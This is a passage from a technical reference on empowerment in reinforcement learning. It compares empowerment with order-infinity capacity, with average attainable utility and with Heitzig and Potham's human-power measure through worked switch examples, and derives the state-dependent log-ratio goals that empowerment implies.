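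If the agent can bring about k outcomes with certainty, M(s′) is 1 for each of them and both measures equal log k. The measures can also be equal when outcomes are uncertain. For example, suppose four lamps are arranged in a ring, and each has a button that lights either that lamp or the next one, with equal probability. The agent can light any given lamp with probability 1/2, so M(s′) sums to 2 over the lamps and the order-infinity capacity is 1 bit. If the agent presses the buttons equally often, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about which lamp will light up, and 1 bit remains once the button is known, so empowerment is also 1 bit. The bound in the proof is exact here because every button that can light a lamp does so with the same probability, and M(s′)/p(s′) is the same for all four lamps.

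In other cases the gap is large. Suppose a dial has 1,024 settings. It lands on the setting the agent chooses with probability 0.1, and otherwise on one of the others at random. The agent can hit any target with probability 0.1, so the sum is 102.4 and the order-infinity capacity is 6.68 bits. Empowerment is 0.532 bits, almost the same as for the noisy switch at p = 0.1. If the switch's two positions are among the same 1,024 possible targets, the switch's average chance of success is 1.8/1,024, or 0.0018. An agent with a random target is therefore about 57 times as likely to hit it with the dial as with the switch.

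Only a small part of the gap between 6.68 and 0.532 bits arises because misses look like successes. If the dial showed a blank whenever it missed, empowerment would rise to exactly 1 bit, because the outcome would reveal all 10 bits of the agent's choice one time in ten. The sum would rise only from 102.4 to 103.3, and the order-infinity capacity from 6.68 to 6.69 bits. The rest of the gap comes from the order of the calculation. Empowerment averages the logarithms, so a 10-bit success that happens one time in ten counts for 1 bit. Order-infinity capacity adds up the chances of success before taking the logarithm.

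### When the rankings reverse

The two switches show that the measures can even rank devices differently. The possible targets are up, down and jammed, so n = 3 for both switches.

| Device | Sum of best chances | Average chance of success | Order-infinity capacity (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy switch, p = 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.600 | 0.848 | 0.531 |
| Noisy switch, p = 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.533 | 0.678 | 0.278 |
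| Noisy switch, p = 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.585 | 0.189 |
| Jamming switch, e = 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.585 | 0.500 |

The noisy switch at p = 0.2 gives a better chance of reaching a random target than the jamming switch at e = 0.5, but only a little over half as much empowerment. At p = 0.25, the noisy switch gives the same average chance as the jamming switch, but its empowerment is 0.189 bits rather than 0.5 bits. So empowerment can't be a function of the average chance.

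The reversal occurs for many values of p and e. The noisy switch has the larger sum when e is greater than 2p, and the jamming switch has more empowerment when e is less than H(p). H(p) is greater than 2p whenever p is between 0 and 0.5, so for any such p, every e between 2p and H(p) reverses the ranking. For p = 0.2, this means any e between 0.4 and 0.722.

Including the jam among the targets helps the jamming switch. If only up and down could be targets, the average chance would be 0.5 for the jamming switch and 0.8 for the other, which is further from empowerment's ranking. Giving the jam more weight could make the average rank this pair as empowerment does, but that leaves open whether a single fixed goal distribution would do so for every set of options.

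If an agent has one target and acts once, only its chance of hitting that target matters. A miss is worth 0 whether it is a jam or the result of the opposite choice. Empowerment instead measures how much the outcome reveals about the action, so a recognisable jam lowers it less than a flip does.

Recognisable failures help someone who sends long messages through the switch. At the highest reliable rate, sending 100 bits takes about 200 uses of the jamming switch and about 360 of the noisy one. Someone who only wants the switch up once is better off with the noisy one, which succeeds 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the jamming one.

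An observer who gets only one guess at the action also does better with the noisy switch, guessing right 80 per cent of the time. With the jamming switch, the observer knows the action half the time and has to toss a coin otherwise, so the guess is right 75 per cent of the time. Order-infinity capacity depends on the best single guess, whereas empowerment is also higher when the observer can rule out alternatives. The ranking of the switches changes at an order α between 3 and 4. At order 3, the noisy switch has a capacity of 0.528 bits and the jamming switch 0.557; at order 4, the figures are 0.573 and 0.564.

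Issa and colleagues find a related difference when they interpret ordinary capacity in terms of guessing. Capacity measures the same kind of improvement, but only for features of the secret that an observer can reliably reconstruct, so it underestimates the leak. Reliable reconstruction is too strict a test for an agent with a single target, because an 80 per cent chance of success is still worth having.

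Issa and colleagues also use an example from Smith that at first seems to make the same point as the switches. One program prints a 64-bit secret if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise prints 1, while another always prints the secret's first 9 bits. If all secrets are equally likely, the mutual information is 8.17 bits for the first program and 9 for the second. Yet someone who sees the output can guess the secret with a probability of at least 1/8 for the first program and only 1/2⁵⁵ for the second.

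But this is a flaw in mutual information for one particular mix of inputs, not in capacity. Both programs are deterministic, so their capacity is the logarithm of the number of different outputs, about 61 bits for the first and 9 for the second. Order-infinity capacity has the same values. The two capacities can rank devices differently only if the devices are unreliable, as the switches are.

### A measure of power that starts from goals

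*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) builds a measure of power directly from the chances of reaching goals. Heitzig and Potham wanted an AI system to increase people's power without having to guess what those people want. Their measure counts the effective number of goals a person can achieve, so it is closely related to the sum of best chances.

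A goal in their framework is a set of states, such as all the states in which a particular door is open. The person achieves the goal by reaching any state in the set. The states in a set must be unreachable from one another, so that nobody can achieve the same goal twice and, without discounting, its value is simply the probability of achieving it. Let V(s, g) be this probability when the person starts in state s and pursues goal g. Their measure of the person's power is

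W(s) = log₂ Σ over g of V(s, g)^ζ

where ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1. V is not the best probability that an ideal agent could achieve. Heitzig and Potham calculate it from a model of how the person would actually behave, including habits, mistakes and expectations about other people, and from what the AI system itself would do.

W is the order-infinity capacity when the person always chooses the best action, each outcome is its own goal, and ζ = 1. The proof above therefore shows that empowerment never exceeds W in this case. Heitzig and Potham prove this inequality for a single decision, but only conjecture that something similar holds for a version of empowerment that adds up information over successive decisions.

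They set ζ above 1 to favour reliability. If a person can choose between two certain outcomes, the sum is 2. If the person can instead choose between two coin tosses, each with its own two possible results, the person can bring about each of the four outcomes with probability 1/2, so the sum is 4 × (1/2)^ζ. This is also 2 at ζ = 1, but it is 1 at ζ = 2, and W falls from 1 bit to 0. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because the outcome always reveals the person's choice, so it doesn't favour reliability as W does when ζ is above 1.

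*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives the formula from a list of axioms. Some of these make power a sum over goals, with the same function applied to the probability of reaching each goal. Another requires that multiplying all the probabilities by the same factor, as a delay would, never changes which of two situations gives more power. This leads to a power law. The logarithm comes from requiring that a person's power in two unrelated situations be the sum of their power in each.

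The requirement that ζ be greater than 1 comes from an axiom that a person gains power when some probability of success moves from a less achievable goal to a more achievable one. For example, changing the chances from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4 raises the sum from 0.5 to 0.52 at ζ = 2 but leaves it unchanged at ζ = 1. The theorem doesn't provide an independent reason to value reliability, since this axiom already assumes that reliability matters.

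Both papers suggest ζ = 2. With that value, if the goals divide the possible outcomes into k groups, W ranges from −log₂ k to log₂ k. It is highest when the person can choose any group with certainty, and lowest when chance picks each group with probability 1/k whatever the person does. If the same outcome occurs whatever the person does, W is 0. Heitzig and Potham interpret the lowest value as a case in which the person is powerless and "nature" is all-powerful. But the person has no influence either when chance picks the group or when the outcome is fixed, and empowerment is 0 in both cases. The difference in W between them comes from predictability, not control.

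### Empowerment with a penalty for uncertainty

For ζ above 1, W is no longer an upper limit on ordinary empowerment. On the noisy switch at p = 0.5, for example, W at ζ = 2 is −1 bit, while empowerment is 0. Instead, W is an upper limit on a version of empowerment with a penalty:

max over π of [I(A; S) − (ζ − 1) · H(S | A)]

The penalty depends on H(S | A), the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once the action is known. At ζ = 1 the penalty disappears, leaving ordinary empowerment. The same two-line proof works with M(s′) replaced by M(s′)^ζ throughout, because the expression in brackets equals the sum of π(a) P(s′ | a) log [P(s′ | a)^ζ / p(s′)]. Heitzig and Potham remark that their proof at ζ = 1 resembles a derivation by Myers and co-authors, whose work on assistance also connects empowerment to reward.

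Raising the penalty ζ above about 1.8 reverses the ranking of the two switches. At ζ = 2, the noisy switch at p = 0.2 has a penalised empowerment of −0.444 bits, compared with −0.5 for the jamming switch at e = 0.5. W is 0.356 bits for the noisy switch and −0.415 bits for the jamming switch. A jamming switch that fails half the time leaves a full bit of uncertainty about the outcome, whereas the noisy switch leaves only 0.722 bits, so a heavier penalty lowers the jamming switch's score more. For this pair, at least, empowerment with a large enough penalty for uncertainty ranks the switches the same way as the chance of hitting a target.

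### Why not make every state a goal?

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham considered the simpler option of treating each final state as a separate goal, but rejected it. They thought single states were too specific for complicated worlds with many agents who can't observe everything. They also noted that the resulting set of goals would cause problems when someone refined the model of the world.

W can fall even when the agent's control is unchanged. For example, a perfectly reliable switch gives 1 bit of power for any ζ. If the model also includes a lamp that glows red or blue at random, whatever the agent does, there are four final states instead of two, and the agent can reach each with a probability of only 1/2. At ζ = 2, the sum drops from 2 to 1 and W drops from 1 bit to 0. If the goals are sets of states, "up" can include both lamp colours, and W stays at 1 bit.

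Ordinary empowerment and order-infinity capacity pass this test. A random detail unrelated to the action splits each best chance into smaller parts with the same total, and you can't learn anything from it about what the agent did. So for single-state goals, the problem comes from combining them with an exponent above 1. But if the agent can choose the lamp's colour, both capacities rise from 1 bit to 2, no matter how little anyone cares about the lamp.

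Using sets of states means that someone has to choose the sets. In an appendix to the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham warn that this choice could distort the measure or leave it open to manipulation, because some goals come in many more variants than others and some are much broader. They therefore offer an alternative in which every single state is a possible goal after all. It is most convenient when the possible histories form a tree, so that there is only one route to each state. If the person aims for the goal one step at a time, power then satisfies an equation similar to Bellman's:

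2^W(s) = 1 + γ^ζ · Σ over s′ of P(s′)^ζ · 2^W(s′)

Here P(s′) is the probability of reaching s′ next when the person aims for it, and γ discounts goals that take longer to reach. The 1 stands for the current state, which counts as a goal already achieved. The formula doesn't require a list of goals, but including the lamp still lowers the result. With ζ = 2 and γ close to 1, the reliable switch scores log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, without the lamp and 1 bit with it.

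In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham also tested their measure in a small grid world where a locked door separated a simulated person from part of the grid. They used ζ = 2 and made each open cell a possible goal. In all five training runs, the AI system learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without any information about which cell the person wanted to reach. But opening the door would also raise the person's empowerment, because it puts more cells within reach. The test therefore shows that the measure can produce helpful behaviour, but not that it does better than empowerment.

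The two are easier to tell apart when people make mistakes. Suppose an AI system can offer someone k options, each leading with certainty to a different outcome. Empowerment is log₂ k and grows without limit as k increases. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the person picks the intended option with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. A longer menu contains more goals but lowers the chance of achieving each one, and W is highest at

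k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about 19 options. At ζ = 1 there is no best number of options, but W never exceeds 4.33 bits however many there are. With 32 options, W is 3.65 bits while empowerment is 5 bits, so the inequality between them fails once the person is no longer a perfect decision-maker.

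## Can any fixed distribution of rewards reproduce empowerment when outcomes are uncertain?

When outcomes are uncertain, no fixed goal distribution ranks sets of options as empowerment does. Giving the jam more weight can correct the order of a single pair of switches, but a different test rules out every distribution at once. The test uses two switches, ranked before and after both are made less reliable in the same way. Average attainable utility gives the same order both times, whatever the goals, while empowerment reverses it. This calculation is original to this reference and not a published theorem, but it needs only arithmetic.

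### A coin that sometimes takes over

Suppose someone builds a hidden coin into a switch. With probability 1/2, the switch works as before. Otherwise, it ignores the agent's action, and a fair coin flip sets it to up or down. The agent sees only the result and can't tell whether the coin flip determined it.

Let R be any reward function on the outcomes up, down and jammed, and let V be the highest expected reward that the agent could get from the original switch. With the coin added, the highest expected reward is

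½ · V + ½ · [R(up) + R(down)]/2

The agent has no influence over the second term, so its best action is the same as before. Averaging over the goal distribution turns V into the original switch's average attainable utility and the second term into a constant that depends on the goals but not on the switch. Adding the coin to two switches therefore halves the difference between their average attainable utilities, and the switch with the higher average still has the higher average. This holds even if the rewards are negative, unbounded or correlated, as long as their averages are finite and the same distribution applies throughout.

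Without the coin, empowerment is 1 − 0.5 = 0.500 bits for the jamming switch with e = 0.5, and 1 − H(0.125) = 1 − 0.544 = 0.456 bits for the noisy switch with p = 0.125.

With the coin, the noisy switch can do the opposite of what the agent intended in two ways. The coin determines the outcome and lands the wrong way with probability 0.25, and the original mechanism determines the outcome and reverses the agent's choice with probability 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.0625. The total error probability is p = 0.3125, so the switch's empowerment is 1 − H(0.3125) = 1 − 0.896 = 0.104 bits.

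The jamming switch now jams with probability 0.25, shows the intended position with probability 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and shows the opposite position with probability 0.25. A jam still carries no information about the action. In the other three-quarters of cases, it acts as a noisy switch that is wrong one time in three, which gives 1 − H(1/3) = 0.082 bits. The jamming switch's empowerment is therefore 0.75 × 0.082 = 0.061 bits.

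| Measure | Jamming switch, e = 0.5 | Noisy switch, p = 0.125 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment in bits, original | 0.500 | 0.456 | +0.044 |
| Empowerment in bits, with coin | 0.061 | 0.104 | −0.043 |
| Three equally likely targets, original | 0.500 | 0.583 | −0.083 |
| Three equally likely targets, with coin | 0.417 | 0.458 | −0.042 |
| Jam is the target 60% of the time, original | 0.500 | 0.350 | +0.150 |
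| Jam is the target 60% of the time, with coin | 0.350 | 0.275 | +0.075 |

To rank the switches as empowerment does, a goal distribution would have to rank the jamming switch higher without the coin and the noisy switch higher with it. No goal distribution can do both, even if we rescale its average attainable utility with an increasing function.

For this pair, a goal distribution favours the jamming switch if the average reward for a jam exceeds the average reward for the two positions by more than a quarter of the average gap between those two positions' rewards. This condition is the same with and without the coin. A distribution that treats all three outcomes alike never meets it, so it favours the noisy switch in both cases, unless every outcome is always worth the same.

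Even if the coin takes over only 3 per cent of the time, the noisy switch is ahead, with 0.426 bits against 0.417.

### Linear gains and quadratic information

On the noisy switch, the agent gets the better of the two positions with probability 1 − p. For any goal, its expected reward is

[R(up) + R(down)]/2 + (1 − 2p) · |R(up) − R(down)|/2

The first term is what a coin toss would give. The second is the gain from having some control, which is proportional to 1 − 2p for every goal and therefore for every average over goals. Empowerment falls much faster than this gain as p rises toward 1/2.

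| Probability of failure (p) | 1 − 2p | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.456 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.189 |
| 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.046 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.007 |

At p = 0.45, an agent gets its preferred position 55 per cent of the time instead of 50. This gain is a tenth of what a perfect switch would give, but the agent's empowerment is less than a hundredth of what it would be with a perfect switch.

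Gumbel rewards, shifted and rescaled to match empowerment in every deterministic world, also match it on the jamming switch, where average attainable utility is exactly 1 − e. They fail on the noisy switch, where they give 1 − 2p. At p = 0.125 this is 0.75, while empowerment is 0.456. Any other fixed distribution that gives 1 at p = 0 and 0 at p = 0.5 fails the same way, because its average attainable utility must lie on the straight line between those points.

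The curve comes from KL divergence. *Linear Information Coupling Problems* (2012) gives the standard approximation for two distributions that are close together. If Q differs from P by a small amount ε · J(x) at each outcome x, then

D(P‖Q) ≈ ½ · ε² · Σ J(x)²/P(x)

There is no term linear in ε because probabilities add up to 1, so whatever one outcome gains the others lose. Expected reward does change in proportion to ε, because the outcomes have different rewards and the gains and losses don't cancel. On the noisy switch near p = 0.5, each action shifts an even split by (1 − 2p)/2 in one direction or the other. The formula gives ½(1 − 2p)² nats, or about 0.72(1 − 2p)² bits, which is 0.0072 at p = 0.45. *Linear Universal Decoding for Compound Channels* (2008) applies the same approximation to very noisy channels, where mutual information behaves like a squared length.

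Noise therefore affects the two quantities at different rates. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) surveys how far added noise brings distributions together. It compares KL divergence with total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If a two-valued outcome passes through a further noisy switch with failure rate δ, total variation shrinks by a factor of |1 − 2δ|, while KL divergence falls to at most (1 − 2δ)² of its former value. The hidden coin has the same effect on the noisy switch as a further switch with δ = 1/4, so it halves total variation and cuts empowerment to at most a quarter of its former value. Empowerment actually falls from 0.456 to 0.104 bits, which is slightly less than a quarter.

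The jamming switch loses a larger share of its empowerment than the noisy switch, keeping only about an eighth. Without the coin, anyone who sees the jamming switch in the up position knows for certain that the agent chose up, but with the coin the chance is only two in three. For the noisy switch, where the position is never certain evidence of the choice, the coin lowers that chance from 87.5 to 68.75 per cent.

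The reversal depends on the coin being hidden. If a lamp came on whenever the coin took over, and the agent's sensor included the lamp, empowerment would be exactly halved, to 0.250 bits for the jamming switch and 0.228 bits for the noisy one. The lamp would not change average attainable utility unless the goals concerned the lamp.

Suppose a sender receives a random message and chooses an action to convey it, and a receiver decodes the outcome by a fixed rule. The chance that the receiver decodes correctly is an average attainable utility, where each message is a goal and the reward for an outcome is the probability that the receiver reads it as that message. Nasser (2017), in *On the Input-Degradedness and Input-Equivalence Between Channels*, proves that one channel is at least as good as another for every rule and every distribution of messages exactly when its set of achievable outcome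 distributions contains the other's. One switch never jams and the other jams half the time whatever the agent does, so neither switch's set contains the other's, and different goals can favour different switches. Empowerment doesn't correspond to any single rule, because the receiver can design a new rule for each channel when capacity is calculated. A fixed reward for "up" can't adjust when "up" becomes weaker evidence of what the agent did.

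### The axiom that empowerment breaks

Economists had already identified the property that the coin test uses. Dekel and colleagues asked when a ranking of menus of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) can be produced by averaging the value of each menu's best choice over uncertain tastes. If each action is a lottery, a switch is a menu of two lotteries.

One of their examples shows that lotteries can distinguish between sets of tastes that rank menus of guaranteed dishes identically. A diner prefers longer menus to shorter ones, which is also how empowerment ranks sets of guaranteed outcomes. With three dishes, at least two sets of equally likely tastes explain this ranking. In the first set, each dish in turn is the favourite, worth 2, and the others are worth 1. In the second, the three tastes are strict orderings that value the dishes at 2, 1 and 0. Suppose a menu offers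 dish 1 and a coin toss between dishes 2 and 3. Adding a coin toss between dishes 1 and 2 contributes nothing under the first set, but under the second it raises the menu's total value across the three tastes from 4.5 to 5. Empowerment is 1 bit with or without the extra lottery, so here it agrees with the first set. Those tastes are random target-state goals plus a constant, but the switches show that the agreement doesn't extend to all lotteries.

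The condition that makes averaging possible is the independence axiom. If menu x is better than menu y, then for any third menu z and any λ above 0 and up to 1,

λx + (1 − λ)z is better than λy + (1 − λ)z

Here λx + (1 − λ)z is the menu of all lotteries formed by mixing one lottery from x with one from z, using weights λ and 1 − λ. The hidden coin is the case where λ is 1/2 and z contains only the fair coin toss. Empowerment is higher for the jamming switch before mixing but higher for the noisy switch afterward, so it violates the axiom.

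In a later corrigendum, Dekel and colleagues found that two of the original theorems needed stronger assumptions. The result used here, which covers rankings in which extra options never hurt, needs no extra assumption. Such a ranking is an average of best choices if and only if it satisfies independence and three milder conditions: the ranking is complete and consistent, small changes in the lotteries don't cause jumps, and the menus aren't all equally good. Extra actions never lower empowerment, and it meets every condition except independence.

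The economists defend the axiom in two steps, and empowerment fails only at the second. In the first, chance openly gives a person either menu x or menu z. Replacing x with y matters only if chance picks that menu, so a person who prefers x to y should also prefer the draw that contains x. The lamp case works this way, and the jamming switch still ranks higher there. The second step treats this open draw as equivalent to the mixed menu. A person who maximises expected utility would make the same choices in both, as an agent with a fixed goal does with the hidden coin. But mixing also changes how much the outcome reveals about the action, so the two are not equivalent for empowerment. As Dekel and colleagues point out, Nehring's theory of menus assumes something like the first step but not the second.

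Another of their theorems replaces independence with a much milder condition, that being able to randomise between items on a menu adds nothing to the menu's value. The value still depends only on the highest expected utility the menu offers under each possible taste, but the person may combine those utilities other than by averaging, for example by taking the lowest. Empowerment satisfies this condition because randomising between existing actions can't increase capacity. So the attainable utilities for all possible goals together determine empowerment, although no fixed weighted average of them ranks options the way empowerment does.

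### Could other kinds of goals work?

Goals can also concern how an outcome came about. The halving argument still applies to goals that depend on the sequence of states the agent passes through, because each complete sequence can be treated as an outcome. It no longer applies if goals also depend on the agent's actions. An agent that wants to "press the up button and see the switch go up" has a reason to press that button even when the coin determines the switch's position, so the action now affects the coin's contribution.

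A simpler comparison rules these goals out too. A device with two buttons that do exactly the same thing has an empowerment of 0, and removing either button leaves it at 0, so all three versions must have the same average attainable utility. Having both buttons is worth at least as much as having either alone for every goal, so the averages can be equal only if the two buttons are worth the same for almost every goal. This must hold whatever outcomes the buttons produce, so the reward can't depend on which button the agent pressed, and the halving argument applies again.

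A history can also record which switch the agent was using, so "up on the jamming switch" could have a different reward from "up on the noisy switch". Formally, this is still one distribution of rewards over histories, but in practice the goals differ from state to state.

The value of a lottery might also not be proportional to its probabilities. For example, an action might have no value for a goal unless it gives at least a 60 per cent chance of up. The halving argument doesn't apply to such goals because mixing in a coin toss can push an action below the threshold. Dekel and colleagues note that a single taste of this kind can produce a ranking of menus that would take several expected-utility tastes to explain.

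Goals like this allow more rankings, but those rankings must still obey the rule in Kreps's theorem that an option adding nothing to a menu also adds nothing to a larger version of it. Empowerment obeys this rule only when outcomes are certain. Suppose the jamming switch at e = 0.5 gets two extra buttons. "Shuffle" produces up or down with probability 0.4 each and a jam with probability 0.2. "Stop" always produces a jam.

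| Available buttons | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|
| Up, down | 0.500 |
| Up, down, shuffle | 0.500 |
| Up, down, stop | 0.585 |
| Up, down, stop, shuffle | 0.618 |

An extra action raises capacity only if its KL divergence from the existing mix of outcomes is greater than the existing capacity. For shuffle, the divergence is 0.278 bits, which is less than the existing capacity of 0.5 bits, so adding the button doesn't raise capacity. When stop is available, the divergence is 0.663 bits, which is more than the existing capacity of 0.585 bits, so adding the same button does raise capacity.

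An average over fixed goals can't behave like this, even if the goals aren't linear in probability. If adding shuffle leaves the average unchanged, then under almost every goal shuffle is no better than the best existing button. Giving the agent another button doesn't change that. The example also rules out sums of powers of success probabilities, such as Heitzig and Potham's measure for a person who always chooses the best action.

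A button can also be useful without adding any empowerment. An agent that only wants to avoid jams succeeds half the time with up and down, and 80 per cent of the time with shuffle.

The example assumes that the agent presses one button rather than choosing between buttons at random. Under expected utility this makes no difference, because randomising between two buttons is never better than pressing the better one. But a goal that isn't linear in probability might favour a particular mix of shuffle and stop, which is available only when both buttons are. The example doesn't show whether such goals could reproduce empowerment.

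The two arguments also don't rule out goals that change with the state, because both apply only when the goals are the same in every comparison. In the coin test, making the jam the target 60 per cent of the time ranks the original switches in the same order as empowerment does, and using three equally likely targets does the same for the switches with the coin. Matching empowerment this way still requires a rule for choosing the goals in advance.

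## Which goals does empowerment imply if the goals may change with the state?

Under one such rule, empowerment exactly equals average attainable utility in every state. The rule's goals reward the agent for outcomes from which an observer could tell which action it took. The rule uses only the transition probabilities, but it selects the goals that best suit the agent's abilities in each state, so an agent with more empowerment is not necessarily better at a goal that someone chose beforehand. This derivation is the reference's own and combines standard results about channel capacity.

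### A goal for every action

Let z be one of the agent's actions in state s, and let P(y | z) be the probability that it leads to outcome y. Let π* be a mix of actions that achieves the capacity, and p*(y) the overall probability of outcome y under that mix. An action is "in use" if π* gives it a probability above zero. Each action in use defines a goal with the rewards

R_z(y) = log [P(y | z) / p*(y)]

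The reward is positive for outcomes that z makes more likely than the mix does, and negative for outcomes that it makes less likely.

The proof needs one fact about capacity. *Analysis of the Convergence Speed of the Arimoto-Blahut Algorithm* (2020) gives it as a necessary and sufficient condition for a mix to be optimal, and *An Improved Lower Bound on Support Size of Capacity-Achieving Inputs* (2026) writes it out in this form for one family of channels:

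D(P(· | a) ‖ p*) ≤ Emp(s) for every action a, with equality if a is in use

Mutual information is the average of these divergences over the mix. If one action diverged from p* by more than the average, taking it slightly more often would raise the mutual information, so the mix could not have been optimal.

Now suppose the agent has the goal that belongs to z but takes some action a. Its expected reward is

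Σ P(y | a) · log [P(y | z) / p*(y)] = D(P(· | a) ‖ p*) − D(P(· | a) ‖ P(· | z))

The first term is at most Emp(s), and the second divergence is never negative, so no action has an expected reward above Emp(s). Action z reaches this bound because it is in use, which makes the first term equal to Emp(s), and its divergence from itself is zero. Choosing at random between actions averages their expected rewards, so it can't exceed the bound either. So z is a best action for its own goal, and the attainable utility of that goal is Emp(s). The same is true of every goal in the set, so the average attainable utility is also Emp(s).

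If z never produces some outcome, the formula gives that outcome a reward of −∞, though a large enough finite penalty would also work. Several mixes may achieve the capacity, for example when either of two buttons turns a lamp red. They all lead to the same p*, according to *On the Optimality of Time Division for Broadcast Channels* (2016), so the rewards don't depend on which mix we choose.

The construction can fail for actions that are not in use. Suppose the noisy switch at p = 0.1 gets a third button that produces "up" with probability 0.8. The formula gives this button a goal that assigns 0.678 bits to up and −1.322 to down. Under that goal, the third button yields 0.278 bits on average and the ordinary up button yields 0.478, so the third button is not the best action for its own goal.

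Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, come close to this result. They study agents that choose among whole policies to maximise the mutual information between the policy and the states it visits. They prove that every policy in use is optimal for some reward function, and that the policies' state distributions all diverge equally from the average one. The log-ratio reward is one such reward function. It also covers goals that give reward at every step, because the expected reward in a randomly timed state is 1 − γ times the discounted total reward.

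### What the switches reward

On the noisy switch at p = 0.1, p* is an even split. Under the goal for the up button, the reward is therefore log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.848 bits for up and log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.322 bits for down. Pressing up gives an expected reward of 0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322 = 0.531 bits, which is the switch's empowerment. Pressing down gives −2.005 bits. Under the goal for the down button, the two rewards are swapped.

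At e = 0.1, the jamming switch gives a reward of 1 bit for the intended position and 0 for a jam, because both buttons cause a jam equally often. Its expected reward is therefore 0.9 bits. The penalty for a flip accounts for 0.232 of the 0.369 bits by which the two switches differ. The remaining 0.137 comes from the flipping switch's smaller reward for success, since an up position that might be the result of a flip is weaker evidence that the agent pressed up.

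Adding the coin changes the rewards under these goals, so they also pass the test with the hidden coin, which no fixed distribution of goals can pass. The table gives the rewards under the goal for pressing up.

| Device | Up | Down | Jam | Expected reward (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy switch, p = 0.125 | 0.807 | −2 | none | 0.456 |
| Noisy switch with coin | 0.459 | −0.678 | none | 0.104 |
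| Jamming switch, e = 0.5 | 1 | −∞ | 0 | 0.500 |
| Jamming switch with coin | 0.415 | −0.585 | 0 | 0.061 |

If the noisy switch kept its original rewards after the coin was added, pressing up would earn −0.070 bits instead of 0.104. The coin makes flips more common, so each one gives less information about the agent's choice and carries a smaller penalty.

In a deterministic world with k reachable outcomes, each goal gives a reward of log k for one outcome. The other outcomes can have any lower reward, including 0, without changing the result. These are target-state goals, except that the reward for reaching the target depends on how many other states the agent could have reached.

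### An observer who guesses the action

Bayes' rule gives another way to write the reward:

R_z(y) = log P(z | y) − log π*(z)

An observer who knows the mix but doesn't see the action initially believes that the agent took z with probability π*(z). After seeing the outcome y, the observer updates this probability to P(z | y). The reward is the change in its logarithm. When the noisy switch goes up, the observer's confidence that the agent pressed up rises from 50 to 90 per cent, so the reward is 0.848 bits. The agent is like a charades player who draws a word and scores by how much more confident the audience becomes that this is the word, whatever it means.

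The observer's beliefs don't have to be correct. Let q(z | y) be any rule that assigns probabilities to actions after each outcome, and give the agent the reward log q(z | y) − log π(z). The average reward is then the mutual information minus the average KL divergence of the correct beliefs from q, so it can't exceed the mutual information and equals it only if q is correct. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra derive this "variational bound" in an appendix to *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016), and Mohamed and Rezende had used it a year earlier for fixed sequences of actions. On the noisy switch at p = 0.1, the average reward is 0.323 bits if the observer is 99 per cent sure of the action after every outcome, 0.208 bits below the empowerment.

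The bound still holds if z is only a label for a goal, and the agent can take whatever action earns the most under it. The outcome can't reveal more about the label than it does about the action, so the average reward still can't exceed the empowerment. Every choice of π and q therefore gives an ordinary goal distribution with fixed rewards for outcomes, and its average attainable utility is at most Emp(s). Empowerment is the highest value that any of these distributions gives:

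Emp(s) = max over π and q of average attainable utility under the rewards log q(z | y) − log π(z)

On the noisy switch, we can see this by fixing the goals that are best at one failure rate and using them at others.

| Probability of failure (p) | Empowerment (bits) | Goals fitted to p = 0.1 | Goals fitted to p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.848 | 0.585 |
| 0.1 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.426 |
| 0.25 | 0.189 | 0.056 | 0.189 |
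| 0.5 | 0 | −0.737 | −0.208 |

Each fixed set of goals gives a straight line that touches the empowerment curve at one point and lies below it everywhere else. Matching empowerment at every value of p therefore requires a different set of goals for each value.

### Hidden goals or a restatement?

A sceptic can say that this only restates the definition, because mutual information is already an average of expected log ratios and calling the log ratio a reward adds nothing. Averaging over goals is also unnecessary here, because every goal has the same attainable utility and a single one would give the same number.

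The rewards also behave unlike ordinary goals. In a room with four exits, one of which leads to the kitchen, the reward for reaching the kitchen is 2 bits. If someone locks one of the other doors, that reward falls to 1.585 bits, although a hungry person wants food just as much as before. The zero point of the rewards is also a choice. Adding a constant to all the rewards in one state leaves the best actions unchanged but raises the attainable utility by that constant, so adding a different constant in each state could produce any ranking of states.

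But these rewards do more than reward an agent for being in a state with high empowerment, because they apply to outcomes and each one gives the agent a reason to prefer one action to another. They also explain why a flip lowers empowerment more than a jam does. The formula with the maximum at least partly answers the charge of circularity. We can describe the whole family of goal distributions, including its zero point, without mentioning capacity or p*, and then say that empowerment uses whichever member suits the agent best. Finding that member takes the same calculation as finding the empowerment, but this doesn't change what the rule means.

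On balance, empowerment does have implicit goals if the goals may change with the state, but they can't be used like an ordinary goal distribution. A goal distribution normally represents what the agent might be asked to do, or what a person might want, and it stays the same while we compare states. Here the agent's abilities in each state determine the goals. If one state has 3 bits of empowerment and another has 2, the agent can do better in the first state at goals picked for the first than it can in the second at goals picked for the second. This comparison doesn't tell us which state is better for any particular goal.

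### Methods that learn these goals

Reinforcement learning researchers arrived at the same form of reward while trying to build agents that could acquire skills before being given a task. Earlier methods could train an agent to reach many goals, but someone had to supply the goals. Gregor and colleagues presented Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC) as a way to learn them.

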